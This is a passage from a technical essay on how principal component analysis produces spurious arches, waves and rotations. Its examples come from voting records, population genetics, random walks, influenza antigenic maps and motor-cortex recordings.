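Diaconis and colleagues attribute horseshoes to orders in which only the short distances are accurate. But under their voting model, PCA of the votes themselves would give an arch even if every distance were exact, because a vote that changes at a cut-point along the scale never changes back, as on the path from A to D. They report that PCA of the real votes gave a picture qualitatively similar to their scaling of the proximities.

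The three-dimensional plot of the 401 members showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Diaconis and colleagues reproduced this with two equal groups, each evenly spaced along its own scale. The proximity between any two members of different groups was 1. PC1 separates the groups. Within each group it also follows part of a cosine wave, because members in the middle, who have allies on both sides, score highest. PC2 is a sine wave along one group and zero on the other, and PC3 reverses this, so each group curves in its own plane.

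The model predicts equal eigenvalues for PC2 and PC3, and in the data they were 0.0076 and 0.0063. It fits PC1 less well. The model predicts that PC1's eigenvalue is about 5 times PC2's, but in the data it was 0.132, about 17 times PC2's. The real parties were probably more united than those in the model.

Diaconis and colleagues sorted the members of each party by that party's own component, so sorting partly explains why the scores rise smoothly. The original distances are better evidence for the order. Members later in the order disagreed more with the first member and less with the last. The order also mostly matched ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group, which rated members on 20 votes.

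The exception was among Republicans. Mary Bono of California and Gil Gutknecht of Minnesota each took the liberal side in three of the 20 votes, but never in the same vote. Both were rated 15%, yet they ranked 248th and 373rd in the order. Position along the Republican horseshoe therefore reflects something besides how liberal a member was, even though the curve looks like the one a single scale would produce.

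### Why the extremes miss the tips

Diaconis and colleagues noticed that the politically most extreme members were slightly closer to the centre than the tips of the horseshoes. This happens because the sine wave, sin(3.67(x − ½)), peaks 93% of the way along the order and falls to 96.5% of its peak by the end. In a party of 200 evenly spaced members, about 14 at each end would lie beyond the peak, and sorting by this score would mix them with roughly the same number of less extreme colleagues. The most extreme member scores lower because, like the first sample in the seven-sample table, they have a neighbour on only one side.

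An inward turn can also reflect real behavior, because members at opposite extremes sometimes vote together, for example when conservatives oppose a bill as too expensive and progressives oppose it for not going far enough. Yu and Rodríguez (2021), in *Spatial Voting Models in Circular Spaces*, found that a standard model with a straight scale ranked the four members of "the Squad", a group on the left wing of the Democratic Party, between 172nd and 203rd from the left in 2019. Adding a second dimension hardly moved them. A model that placed members on a circle instead explained votes consistently better from the 112th House (elected in 2010) onwards.

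In the 2005 votes, disagreement kept growing towards the far end of the order, which fits a bend produced by the order alone. If the extremes vote together, disagreement should stop growing and then fall. Such a fall would still not prove a closed loop, because a circular model can fit better than a straight one even when the far left and far right are not next to each other.

### How little a horseshoe needs

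De Leeuw traces horseshoes to total positivity, a broader property that requires neither the exponential kernel nor even spacing. Its simplest form applies to any two rows and two columns of the similarity table, with the points in order. The similarity between the earlier row and earlier column, multiplied by the similarity between the later row and later column, must be at least as large as the product from pairing them crosswise. With the kernel ρ^|i−j|, for example, pairing points 1 and 2 with themselves gives 1 × 1, while pairing them with each other gives ρ × ρ.

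This simple form is enough for correspondence analysis to produce an arch. The full property puts similar conditions on larger sets of rows and columns, and it determines the number of folds. The first eigenvector has no sign changes, the second has one, the third has two, and so on. A bell-shaped kernel, e^(−(x−y)²), has the full property at any spacing.

The argument needs a further step for PCA because centring does not preserve total positivity. De Leeuw uses symmetry about the middle of the order, which centring does preserve. If symmetric and antisymmetric eigenvectors alternated before centring, they still alternate afterwards. This step relies on the Toeplitz form, which requires even spacing if similarity depends on distance. With uneven spacing, PCA can still produce an arch, but the fold need not be in the middle.

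### Waves on genetic maps

Genetic data are ordered in two dimensions, by location on a map. Menozzi, Piazza and Cavalli-Sforza (1978) applied PCA to the frequencies of 38 gene variants in populations across Europe and the Near East. They mapped the scores of each component the way elevation is mapped. PC1 held close to 30% of the information and formed a gradient that agreed with the archaeological record of the spread of farming. They took this as support for the view that farmers had migrated, rather than only their techniques spreading. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues later made such maps for other continents and interpreted gradients and waves on them as traces of particular migrations.

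One early criticism of the maps was that researchers had to estimate gene frequencies for places with no samples. Sokal, Oden and Thomson (1999), in *A problem with synthetic maps*, argued from real and simulated data that the resulting maps were subject to large errors. This criticism left open whether better data would make the interpretation reliable.

In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008), Novembre and Stephens raised a problem that better data cannot fix. They simulated a 31 by 31 grid of populations that exchanged migrants at a constant, uniform rate. No population expanded or was the source of the others, but genetic similarity fell with distance. They sampled a 15 by 15 grid of these populations at 500 positions in the genome, applied PCA and mapped the scores.

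In all ten runs, PC1 was a gradient across the map and PC2 was a perpendicular gradient. PC3 was usually a saddle, high in two opposite corners and low in the other two, and PC4 was usually a mound or a bowl. These are the two-dimensional versions of the waves on a line. On a grid, each eigenvector is approximately the product of two cosines, one along each side. JPEG compresses images with a fixed set of such waves because they work nearly as well as running PCA on each set of images.

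The direction of the PC1 gradient varied between runs. On a square map the two gradients have equal variance, so chance determines PC1's direction. On an elongated map PC1 would tend to follow the long axis, whichever way people had moved. About 10 of the 45 pairs of runs had roughly the same PC1 and PC2 maps, although their histories were independent. A match between a genetic gradient and an archaeological one is therefore weaker evidence of migration than it appears to be.

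A statistically significant component is probably more than noise, but it need not correspond to a separate event. Novembre and Stephens also simulated 100 populations along a line and sampled 50 individuals at 1,000 positions in the genome. Twelve of the 49 possible components passed a standard test at the 5% level. They suggested that squares and other functions of the early components might replace some of the later ones in studies that link genes to disease and need to correct for ancestry.

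Novembre and Stephens also tested the idea on the greenish warbler, a species whose range forms a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. The two ends of the ring overlap in Siberia, where birds from the two sides do not interbreed. An earlier study had recorded 62 DNA markers in 105 birds. Novembre and Stephens left out five sites that lay off the central ring, and the remaining data formed a horseshoe when plotted. PC1 followed position along the ring and PC2 followed distance from its midpoint, while PC3 had no clear relation to geography. Although the range forms a ring, the genetic order stays open because no genes pass between the two ends.

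The simulations show that gradients and waves on a map are not enough to infer a particular migration, but they do not show that the migration never happened. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, explains why PCA alone cannot determine whether it did. The scores follow from the average time since each pair of genomes last shared an ancestor, so two histories with the same average times give the same expected plot.

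Even when an expansion did take place, its direction is hard to read from the map. The review *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* describes later simulations by François and colleagues, in which farmers spread across Europe and interbred to varying degrees with hunter-gatherers. The PCA gradient often ran at right angles to the expansion. The cause was allele surfing, in which gene variants that happen to be at the front become common as it advances. Different variants can become common in neighbouring parts of the front, so genetic differences build up along it.

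Many researchers now think that farmers did migrate into Europe from the Near East, so Menozzi and colleagues were probably right about that. But their map was weak evidence for it, because similar gradients would have appeared without any expansion.

One response is to model the waves and subtract them. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) combined PCA with kriging, a method of spatial interpolation, to separate population structure from the similarity of neighbours. Like detrending in ecology, this correction may also remove a real pattern, such as a smooth gradient left by a population expansion.

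## Random walks: why their projections are Lissajous curves

A random walk moves by adding an independent random step to its current position. Its path is not smooth, and the distance between two points does not level off as the number of steps between them grows. Yet PCA of a random walk in many dimensions produces a cleaner arch than those in ecology or voting data, and the later components are regular waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived these curves in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* to compare them with PCA plots of neural networks in training.

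### Steps at right angles

After t steps the walker is at x_t = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_t, where each step ξ is a list of d random numbers with mean zero. We can choose units so that the average squared length of a step is 1.

The inner product of two steps in d dimensions is a sum of d products that average zero, so the products mostly cancel. If every direction has equal variance and each step has a squared length of about 1, the inner product is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. The steps are therefore nearly at right angles to each other when dimensions far outnumber steps.

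The squared distance between positions i and j is then |i − j|, the number of steps between them, as in the four-position case, the path from A to D. This distance doesn't depend on which random steps were taken, so two walks with unrelated steps produce almost the same table of distances, and therefore almost the same PCA plot.

### Half waves

The centred Gram matrix G of n positions is easiest to solve through its inverse. Let D be the matrix that takes the difference between each position and the next. Applied to the positions, D recovers the n − 1 steps between them, and since these have length 1 and are at right angles, DGDᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Dᵀ on the left and D on the right gives

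LGL = L, where L = DᵀD.

L and G both turn a constant list into zeros, and each undoes the other on lists that average zero, so G is the pseudo-inverse of L.

The matrix L has 2 along the diagonal, except for a 1 in the first and last places, and −1 next to the diagonal. It is the Laplacian of a path graph, a chain in which each point is linked to the next. Multiplying a list of scores by L replaces each score with the sum of its differences from its neighbours. Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, had already used this matrix to find the variances.

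Its eigenvectors are the cosines

u_k(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for t = 1 to n.

The identity from the months example shows that, away from the ends, L multiplies such a wave by 2 − 2cos(πk/n). Position 1 has no earlier neighbour, so one difference is missing there. But the cosine peaks halfway between position 1 and an imaginary position 0, so both positions would have the same score. The missing difference would therefore be zero, so omitting it changes nothing. The same is true at the other end.

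For a random walk, each wave has to be level at the ends. In the seven-sample table, it had to be zero at the missing neighbours, which pulled the end scores inwards. PC1 therefore keeps the positions of the walk in order from one end to the other, and the plot is always an arch rather than a horseshoe.

G has the same eigenvectors as L, with eigenvalues λ_k = 1/(2 − 2cos(πk/n)). The scores on component k are

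√(2λ_k/n) · cos(πk(t − ½)/n).

For n = 4 this gives the eigenvalues 1.707, 0.5 and 0.293 found earlier. In a long walk the half step has little effect, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write the wave as cos(πkt/n). PC1 is half a wave, PC2 is a whole wave, and PC3 is one and a half waves. Plotting any two of them against each other gives a Lissajous curve.

Deheuvels (2006), in *Karhunen-Loève expansions of mean-centered Wiener processes*, proved this result for Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with many tiny steps. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) credits Hess (2000) with an earlier treatment in continuous time. The *Covariance analysis* page in the manual for GROMACS, a molecular simulation program, suggests checking principal components for these cosines because random diffusion produces them.

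### A shortcut that closes the walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derived the cosines differently. They replaced the Toeplitz matrix that turns positions into steps with the circulant matrix that differs from it in one corner, since the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are already known. Strictly, however, the circulant matrix describes a closed walk, whose last step returns to the start, as they mention in a footnote.

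*PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022), a blog post that reworks the derivation, shows that the circulant matrix for a closed walk has eigenvalues 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), each shared by a pair of whole waves, as for the months. PC1 and PC2 would each hold 30% of the variance, and their plot would be a circle. The components of an open walk are unpaired half waves, and PC1 holds four times as much variance as PC2.

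Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use πk/n instead of 2πk/n in their printed formulas for the random walk, so the formulas are correct for an open walk even though the argument leads to a closed one. They also wrote that they had corrected errors in Moore and Ahmed's matrix and total variance, but Moore and Ahmed's values are correct for centred positions.

### An exact parabola

Write θ for π(t − ½)/n, which runs from almost 0 to almost π during the walk. PC1 is a₁cos θ and PC2 is a₂cos 2θ, where a₁ and a₂ are the amplitudes. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1,

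PC2 = a₂(2 · PC1²/a₁² − 1).

This is a parabola, and the only approximation is treating the steps as being at right angles to each other. In a long walk, a₂ is half of a₁, so if we rescale the plot to make PC1 run from −1 to 1, the curve is PC2 = PC1² − ½. PC3 is a cubic function of PC1, because cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ, and each later component is a polynomial one degree higher than the last. We can therefore calculate all of a position's other scores from its PC1 score, which makes this the purest case of an order-only bend.

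The curve also distorts the walker's speed. All steps have about the same length, but the cosines are flat at the ends, so the points crowd together there. The first tenth of a long walk covers only 2.4% of the range of PC1, while the middle tenth covers 15.6%. On the plot, the walker seems to start slowly, speed up in the middle and slow down on reaching a destination.

*The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post by the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, describes how such a plot misled him and Nina Panickssery. They were running a program that wanders at random among the possible weights of a neural network. Every overall measure suggested that the program was stable, but its top two components traced a curve, so they concluded that it must be biased in some hidden directions. Vaintrob realised the mistake only after plotting a plain random walk.

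### How the variance divides

The sum of the eigenvalues of G equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of positions, divided by n. For the random walk this comes to (n² − 1)/6. When n is large, 2 − 2cos(πk/n) is close to (πk/n)², so λ_k is close to n²/(π²k²). Dividing by the total gives component k's share of the variance:

6/(π²k²).

| Component | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
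| 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 95.1% |

Both papers round the combined share of the first two components up to 80%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein began with a total variance about three times too large, because they did not centre the positions before adding up the variance. They then required the shares to add up to one, which removed the error.

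The theory was tested on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the gap between the predicted and observed waves was generally smaller than the width of the plotted lines. The predicted shares of variance also matched the observed ones, except among the last and smallest components.

*Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) proved that series which behave like random walks produce a few dominant principal components even if they have no common factor. Standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also select only a few factors for such series. Economists often use PCA to reduce hundreds of series to a few factors, so they have had to reconsider the common assumption that a steep fall in variance after the first few components is a sign that a few causes drive the data.

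Their later paper recounts how the economist Harald Uhlig came across the effect while discussing a study of 245 quarterly series. Uhlig generated independent series with similar persistence, meaning that each value stayed close to the one before, and extracted components from them. These explained almost the same share of variance as the components of the real data, so Uhlig at first suspected a coding error. The comparison shows that the explained variance is not evidence of common causes in the real economy, although such causes may still exist.

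### Drift, momentum and uneven steps

Suppose every step also includes the same small drift of length m in one direction. The squared distance between two positions becomes |i − j| + m²(i − j)². The drift adds up while the random steps partly cancel, so even a weak drift eventually dominates. Over 1,000 steps, a drift of 4.5% of the step length contributes as much variance as all the random movement and raises PC1's share from 61% to about 80%.

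As Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein remark, PC1 of a long walk with drift picks out the drift. The remaining components are those of the random walk with its straight-line trend removed, although the paper likens them to a walk without drift. PC1 of a driftless walk is half a wave, and its correlation with a steady drift is 0.99, so it cannot reappear as PC2, which has to be uncorrelated with PC1. The leading component of the detrended walk is the whole wave cos(2πt/n), so PC2 has the same shape as it does without drift.

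Only PC1 changes, from half a wave to a straight ramp. The plot of PC2 against PC1 becomes one full wave of a cosine. Its arms flare outwards and level off at the tips, whereas the arms of a parabola would keep getting steeper. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw a slight flare of this kind in a trained image network.

Momentum makes each step continue part of the previous one. The walker's velocity is v_t = γv_{t−1} + ξ_t, with γ between 0 and 1, and the walker moves by v_t. Their formula for the variances simplifies to the ordinary λ_k divided by

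1 + γ² − 2γcos(πk/n).

This is close to (1 − γ)² for all slow waves, so the first components keep their relative sizes. Fast waves lose variance because momentum smooths out sudden turns. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 steps, the hundredth component's variance relative to PC1 is a tenth of what it would be without momentum. The formula matched simulations except for the first components at γ = 0.999, where the effect of momentum lasted about as long as the walk.

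Steps can also have more variance in some directions than in others. The projections are still close to Lissajous curves as long as many directions contribute. The effective rank, which is the total variance of a step divided by its variance in the direction with the most variance, measures roughly how many do. In one of Moore and Ahmed's simulated walks, 14 of the 100 dimensions each had 100 times the variance of each of the others. The effective rank is 14.9, so that walk behaves roughly as if it had 15 dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein gave a 1,000-step walk in 1,000 dimensions a random pattern of variances, and its projections were noisier but still recognisable Lissajous curves.

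The waves change if the steps change in size over time. Deheuvels solved the case where the variance of the steps follows a power of time, and the cosines become Bessel functions, which are waves with uneven spacing. PC2 still turns only once, but if the step variance falls steadily to zero, Deheuvels's formula puts the turn 39% of the way through the walk instead of 50%. A turn away from the middle is therefore not enough to show that something happened at that moment.

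### A pull towards a centre

In an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, something pulls the walker back towards a centre, more strongly the farther away it is:

x_t = (1 − α)x_{t−1} + ξ_t.

The number α is the strength of the pull. With α = 0 the process is a random walk, and with α = 1 each position is independent of the previous one.

A walker that starts at the centre at first moves almost as if there were no pull. After roughly 1/(2α) steps, if α is small, the pull balances the tendency to wander off, at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the centre. For α = 0.01, that is about 50 steps and a distance of about seven step lengths. In many dimensions, the walker practically never returns to the centre but wanders around a sphere of that radius.

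Once the walker has settled there, positions j steps apart have a similarity proportional to (1 − α)^j. This is the same exponential kernel that described the voting data, with a range of about 1/α steps, so the earlier solution applies. A walk of 1/α steps gives the arch found for s = 2, and a walk ten times as long gives the horseshoe found for s = 0.2.

With still longer walks the curves dissolve. The variance of component k is approximately proportional to

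1/(α² + (1 − α)(πk/n)²),

although Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula for this process has the closed-walk frequency 2πk/n in place of πk/n. As long as πk/n is much smaller than α, the first term dominates and the components have nearly equal variances. PCA cannot then separate one wave from the next, because the small departures from right angles are enough to mix them. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this affects some 30 components.

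In simulations of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the plots for α = 0.0001 were almost identical to those of a random walk. They began to differ visibly at α = 0.001, where 1/α equals the number of steps, and at α = 0.1 they were unrecognisable.

In real data the pull probably varies from one direction to another. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the walker then travels farthest along the weakly pulled directions, so these dominate the plot, and a few of them can be enough to preserve the curves. Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, studied series with different pulls, where the record was between 0 and 10 times as long as 1/α. The components were still wave-like, and PC1 still accounted for 38% of the variance.

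### When steps outnumber dimensions

The projections are still Lissajous curves when a walk has more steps than dimensions. The argument so far seems to fail in this case, because a space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to each other.

Deheuvels's expansion explains why. Each coordinate of the walk is a sum of the waves √2·cos(πkt)/(πk), with t running from 0 to 1, each multiplied by its own independent random number. In d dimensions, each wave therefore has d random numbers, which together give a direction in space. If the directions of different waves are at right angles, they are the principal components. Only the first few directions matter, because the slow waves hold most of the variance. The cosine of the angle between two of these directions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions, however many steps the walk has.

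Onatski and Wang's simulations confirm that PC1's match with the predicted wave depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the number of steps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the typical shortfall with 20 dimensions was 0.228 for 20 steps and 0.219 for 1,000 steps. With 20 steps, raising the number of dimensions from 20 to 1,000 reduced the shortfall from 0.228 to 0.007.

A random walk needs more dimensions to produce the curve than to produce the high variance on PC1. In Vaintrob's plots, a walk in 5 dimensions looked random, 250 points in 25 dimensions looked suspiciously orderly, and the curve was obvious in 500 dimensions. Moore and Ahmed found that PC1's average share of the variance stayed close to 61% in both 10 and 100 dimensions, whatever the length of the walk, though it varied more between walks in fewer dimensions. A PC1 share of about 61% is therefore poor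 evidence about how many directions a process moves in.

### Influenza on a flat map

Moore and Ahmed were interested in the influenza virus H3N2, which has circulated in people since 1968 and keeps changing, so that antibodies against older strains protect less well against newer ones. Laboratories measure this by testing how far they can dilute a blood serum before its antibodies no longer stop a strain from clumping red blood cells. Immunologists treat the results as distances between strains and sera in an "antigenic space".

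In 2004 Derek Smith, Alan Lapedes and colleagues fitted these distances with a two-dimensional map. It predicted measurements they had held back, with a correlation of roughly 80%, and adding more dimensions helped little. A reader could easily conclude that the underlying space has two dimensions, though Smith and his colleagues made no claim about how many it has.

Moore and Ahmed repeated the procedure on artificial strains and sera generated by a random walk in 100 dimensions. They fitted maps of 2 to 20 dimensions to 90% of the distances and predicted the rest. Here too, using more than two dimensions did not improve the predictions. The success of a two-dimensional map therefore does not show that the virus varies in only two dimensions.

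Scaling methods that use only the rank order of distances can fit an entire high-dimensional random walk perfectly in one dimension. The distance between two positions in the walk grows as the square root of the number of steps between them, so the distances have the same rank order as those between evenly spaced points on a straight line.

To estimate the true number of dimensions, Moore and Ahmed averaged the map positions for each year. In a high-dimensional random walk, the squared distance between years should grow in proportion to the time between them, while in a low-dimensional walk chance makes the growth irregular. In the influenza data, the squared distance grew steadily. Moore and Ahmed compared the data with 10,000 simulated walks for each number of dimensions, and judged fewer than ten dimensions unlikely and 30 or more quite likely. This estimate is less secure than the simulation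 with the flat map because it relies on positions from a fitted map and assumes that the virus moved in some kind of random walk. They did also consider walks that avoid their own past.

Selection could also give the virus a direction. In the model from *Canalization of the evolutionary trajectory of the human influenza virus* (Bedford, Rambaut and Pascual, 2011), immunity builds up behind the virus, so mutations that carry it further forward spread best and its path becomes nearly straight. Bedford, Rambaut and Pascual also expected the underlying space to have many dimensions, even though two are enough for a map. Moore and Ahmed consider the model compatible with their findings, but they found that squared distance grows in proportion to time. On a perfectly straight path at constant speed, it would grow with the square of time.

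They also proposed a way to expose false low dimensionality when the full coordinates are available, which is to run PCA on the first half of a walk and measure the variance of the second half along the same directions. In a random walk with equal variance in every direction, the first half's PC1 is only the direction the walk happened to take, and the second half is no more likely to follow it than any other. In their simulation, most of PC1's extra variance disappeared in the second half. When they also cut the second half into stretches of 25 steps and averaged the results, all 100 directions had about the same variance. In the walk with 14 favoured dimensions, the same procedure correctly found 14 directions with more variance than the rest.

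## Small shifts in time or space: phantom oscillations

PCA can also produce waves from a signal that rises and falls only once, if the signal appears at slightly different times in different columns of the table. Neuroscientists often have tables like this, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. Plotting a component's scores against time gives a curve that summarises the activity of many neurons. If every neuron responded to an event with the same brief burst at the same instant, one component would describe the whole table. When some neurons respond slightly earlier than others, additional components appear that look like oscillations.

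### A bump and its derivatives

Let z(t) be the burst, a smooth bump. Neuron i has activity a_i z(t + τ_i), where a_i is the strength of its response and τ_i is how early it comes. A Taylor expansion approximates the shifted bump by the original bump and its derivatives:

z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τz′(t) + τ²z″(t)/2.

Every neuron's activity is therefore roughly a mixture of the bump, its slope z′ and its curvature z″. If the shifts are small, average to zero and are unrelated to the strengths, PC1 resembles the bump and PC2 its slope. PC3 resembles the curvature, with part of the bump added to make it uncorrelated with PC1. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so PC2 changes sign once. The curvature is positive at both feet of the bump and negative at the top, so PC3 changes sign twice.

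A Gaussian bump, z(t) = e^(−t²/2w²), has an exact solution. Suppose the shifts also follow a Gaussian distribution, with standard deviation σ, and the recording is long enough for centring to make little difference. The similarity of two moments t and s is then proportional to

e^(−(t−s)²/4w² − (t+s)²/(4w²+8σ²)).

The eigenvectors of this kernel are Hermite functions, which are Gaussians multiplied by polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each has one more sign change than the last. Each component's variance is r times the previous one's, where r = (q − 1)/(q + 1) and q = √(1 + 2σ²/w²).

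| Spread of shifts | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = w/2 | 89.9% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| σ = w | 73.2% | 19.6% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| σ = 2w | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

In the last row, components that change sign account for half of the variance, although each neuron's activity rises and falls only once.

Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a loop. The path leaves the resting state, swings to one side as activity rises, crosses over at the peak and returns on the other side. The loop also closes in the full space, because every neuron returns to its resting level. But the path goes round only once, so a closed loop is not evidence of an oscillation.

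Larger shifts give purer waves. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) applied PCA to 1,000 copies of a random 250-value signal, each shifted by a random amount, with values pushed off one end reappearing at the other. The components were sine waves that matched the largest terms in the signal's Fourier series. Because the shifts wrap around, the positions form a cycle, like the months, but here which wave comes first depends on the signal's own spectrum.

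### Neurons recorded in different sessions

Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, suspected this effect in their own results. Their method separates activity related to the stimulus, the decision and the passage of time before extracting components. In one experiment, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed a button to report which had the higher frequency. In the pooled data from 832 prefrontal neurons, the second and third decision-related components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one.

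Kobak and colleagues considered these probable artifacts rather than two further signals involved in making the decision, because the neurons came from many separate sessions and the onset of a self-timed response can vary by hundreds of milliseconds. They derived the second component from the first two terms of the Taylor expansion in an appendix. They also simulated randomly shifted Gaussian bumps, whose later components looked like Fourier harmonics.

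The derivation shows that jitter between sessions is enough to produce such components, but neurons within one session may also respond at different times. The weights could help distinguish these causes. A neuron's weight is proportional to a_i on the first component and a_iτ_i on the second, so the ratio of the second weight to the first estimates its shift. If neurons from the same session had similar ratios, jitter between sessions would be the likely cause.

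The same problem occurs in space when researchers combine brain scans from different people, because a given functional region lies in a slightly different place in each brain. *Smooth Principal Component Analysis over two-dimensional manifolds with an application to Neuroimaging* (2016) warns that this misalignment can introduce fictitious effects into the components. With curves, researchers usually correct misalignment by shifting or stretching each one until they line up. The paper proposes a penalty on rough components, which should suppress the finer artifacts. However, a broad contrast between the two sides of a region is already smooth, so the penalty might not remove it.

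### Smoothness as a second cause

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) brought these cases together and identified two causes, smoothness and shifts. Smoothness means that neighbouring moments or places are similar, and it also caused the waves in the voting and genetic data. It can produce waves along a whole recording even without any particular event, whereas a shifted bump produces them only around the time of the bump.

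In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) trace the effect of smoothness back to work from 1992 in which PCA of natural images gave Fourier components. They compare PCA to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow variations in a signal and discards the fast ones. They warn that very different data can give the same components, and illustrate this with a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

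*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) identifies phantom oscillations by the pattern seen in random walks, where each component has one frequency and the slowest comes first. The paper compares this pattern with the embeddings of proton numbers in a neural network trained on nuclear physics. The first two components of the embeddings separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness cannot explain this, because it would put neighbouring numbers together. The paper also found periodicity in the plot, but this is weaker evidence against phantom oscillations, which are periodic too.

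Ordinary cross-validation, which checks a pattern on held-out data, doesn't rule out phantom oscillations, because both parts of the data will give the same waves if they are equally smooth or contain similar shifts. It is more useful to compare the results with those from artificial data that share these properties but contain no oscillation.

Dyer and Kording suggest using models that match how the data arose, such as ones that recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. They caution that more flexible models can also find structure that isn't there, and conclude that a result from any such method is "compatible with a large family of potential realities". One of their examples is jPCA, which neuroscientists designed to find rotations.

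### Rotations in the motor cortex

In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates during a reach. They called this oscillation "something quite unexpected for a non-periodic behavior", since a reach happens only once. Researchers had long described neurons in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, as representing features of a movement such as direction or speed. Churchland and colleagues proposed instead that the neurons form a dynamical system, in which the current state of the population determines the next. In their account, preparing a movement sets the starting state, and the system then generates the pattern of muscle activity by itself.

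Their evidence came from jPCA. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, describe its three steps. For each neuron, the analyst subtracts the average response over all conditions (here, different reaches). PCA then reduces the activity to six components. Finally, the analyst fits the equation

ẋ = Mx,

where x is the position in these six dimensions and ẋ its velocity. The matrix M must be skew-symmetric, meaning that entries mirrored across its diagonal have opposite signs. This makes the velocity Mx perpendicular to x, so the fitted path keeps a constant distance from the centre and rotates around it. The plot shows the plane with the strongest rotation.

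Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, showed that a population without a dynamical system can also produce rotations. They simulated 200 neurons, each tuned to hand velocity, during reaches in 13 directions. Each neuron fired in a bell-shaped burst with its own delay relative to the movement, and the delays had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. The later principal components were Fourier-like waves that no individual neuron showed. jPCA found clear rotations, and pure rotation accounted for 79% of what an unrestricted linear model could explain, compared with 77% for real recordings. The rotations strengthened quickly once the delays varied by more than the width of the burst, much as the later components gain variance in the table for the Gaussian bump.

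In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) looked for such delays in Churchland's data, which covered 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. When they sorted the neurons by the time of peak activity, a wave of activity ran across the population in roughly the same order for every reach. They then averaged the activity of the early, middle and late thirds of the neurons and plotted the three averages against each other, which produced curved paths like those from jPCA.

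In another simulation, they gave each neuron a Gaussian response slightly later than the previous neuron's, with a random strength for each reach. jPCA returned circles when some reaches started later than others. When all reaches started together, it returned noise, because subtracting the average response removed the wave that all reaches shared. jPCA also returned no circles when all the neurons responded at once.

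Lebedev and colleagues concluded that jPCA mainly illustrates the order in which neurons become active. This order could come from connections between the neurons, a shared input or successive stages of processing. The researchers also used regression to turn the recordings into a circle and a figure of eight, and both fits worked on held-out reaches. This second demonstration is weaker evidence against jPCA because the regression was fitted directly to the desired curve, whereas jPCA fits a skew-symmetric matrix with only 15 free parameters to six components.

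### What the controls can rule out

Michaels and colleagues had developed a stricter control for the problem they found. They reassigned each neuron's responses to different reaches, separately for each neuron, then kept swapping responses until the covariances between neurons were at least 95% similar to the originals. This breaks the link between each reach and the joint activity of the population but preserves each neuron's delay.

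The simulated velocity-tuned neurons rotated about as well after this treatment as before (p = 0.71). A simulated dynamical system, built from two oscillators whose phases and amplitudes varied between reaches, rotated much less (p < 0.001). So did the real recordings (p < 0.001), whose original rotation was 4.1 standard deviations above the average for the reshuffled data. Delays alone therefore do not explain all of the rotation. But the test generally needed more than 30 neurons and 8 reaches to detect this, and it would miss a dynamical system whose oscillations had the same phase in every reach.

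Lebedev and colleagues object that reshuffling can make data unsuitable for jPCA, so that rotations disappear for a technical reason. The objection has some merit, since simple reshuffling destroyed the rotations even in the velocity-tuned population. But matching the covariances restored them in that population, so the stricter test does not automatically remove rotations.

Elsayed and Cunningham's control generates artificial data with the same averages and correlations across time, neurons and conditions as the recordings, but no further coordination. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, a study of people with paralysis, used it to test whether rotations were surprising given the smoothness of the data, which is one of Shinn's two causes. Failing the test is hard to interpret when there are few signals. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent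 with a feedback controller*, rotations in neural activity passed a version of the test, but failed when the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the number of muscle and limb movement signals.

Other evidence for a dynamical system doesn't depend on loops. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* arranged recordings in a three-way table of neurons, conditions and times, then compared how many basic patterns were needed to describe the data across neurons and across conditions. Data from the visual cortex needed fewer patterns across neurons, as one would expect if activity reflects something outside the brain. Data from the motor cortex needed fewer across conditions, and among the existing models the paper tested, only dynamical ones reproduced this result.

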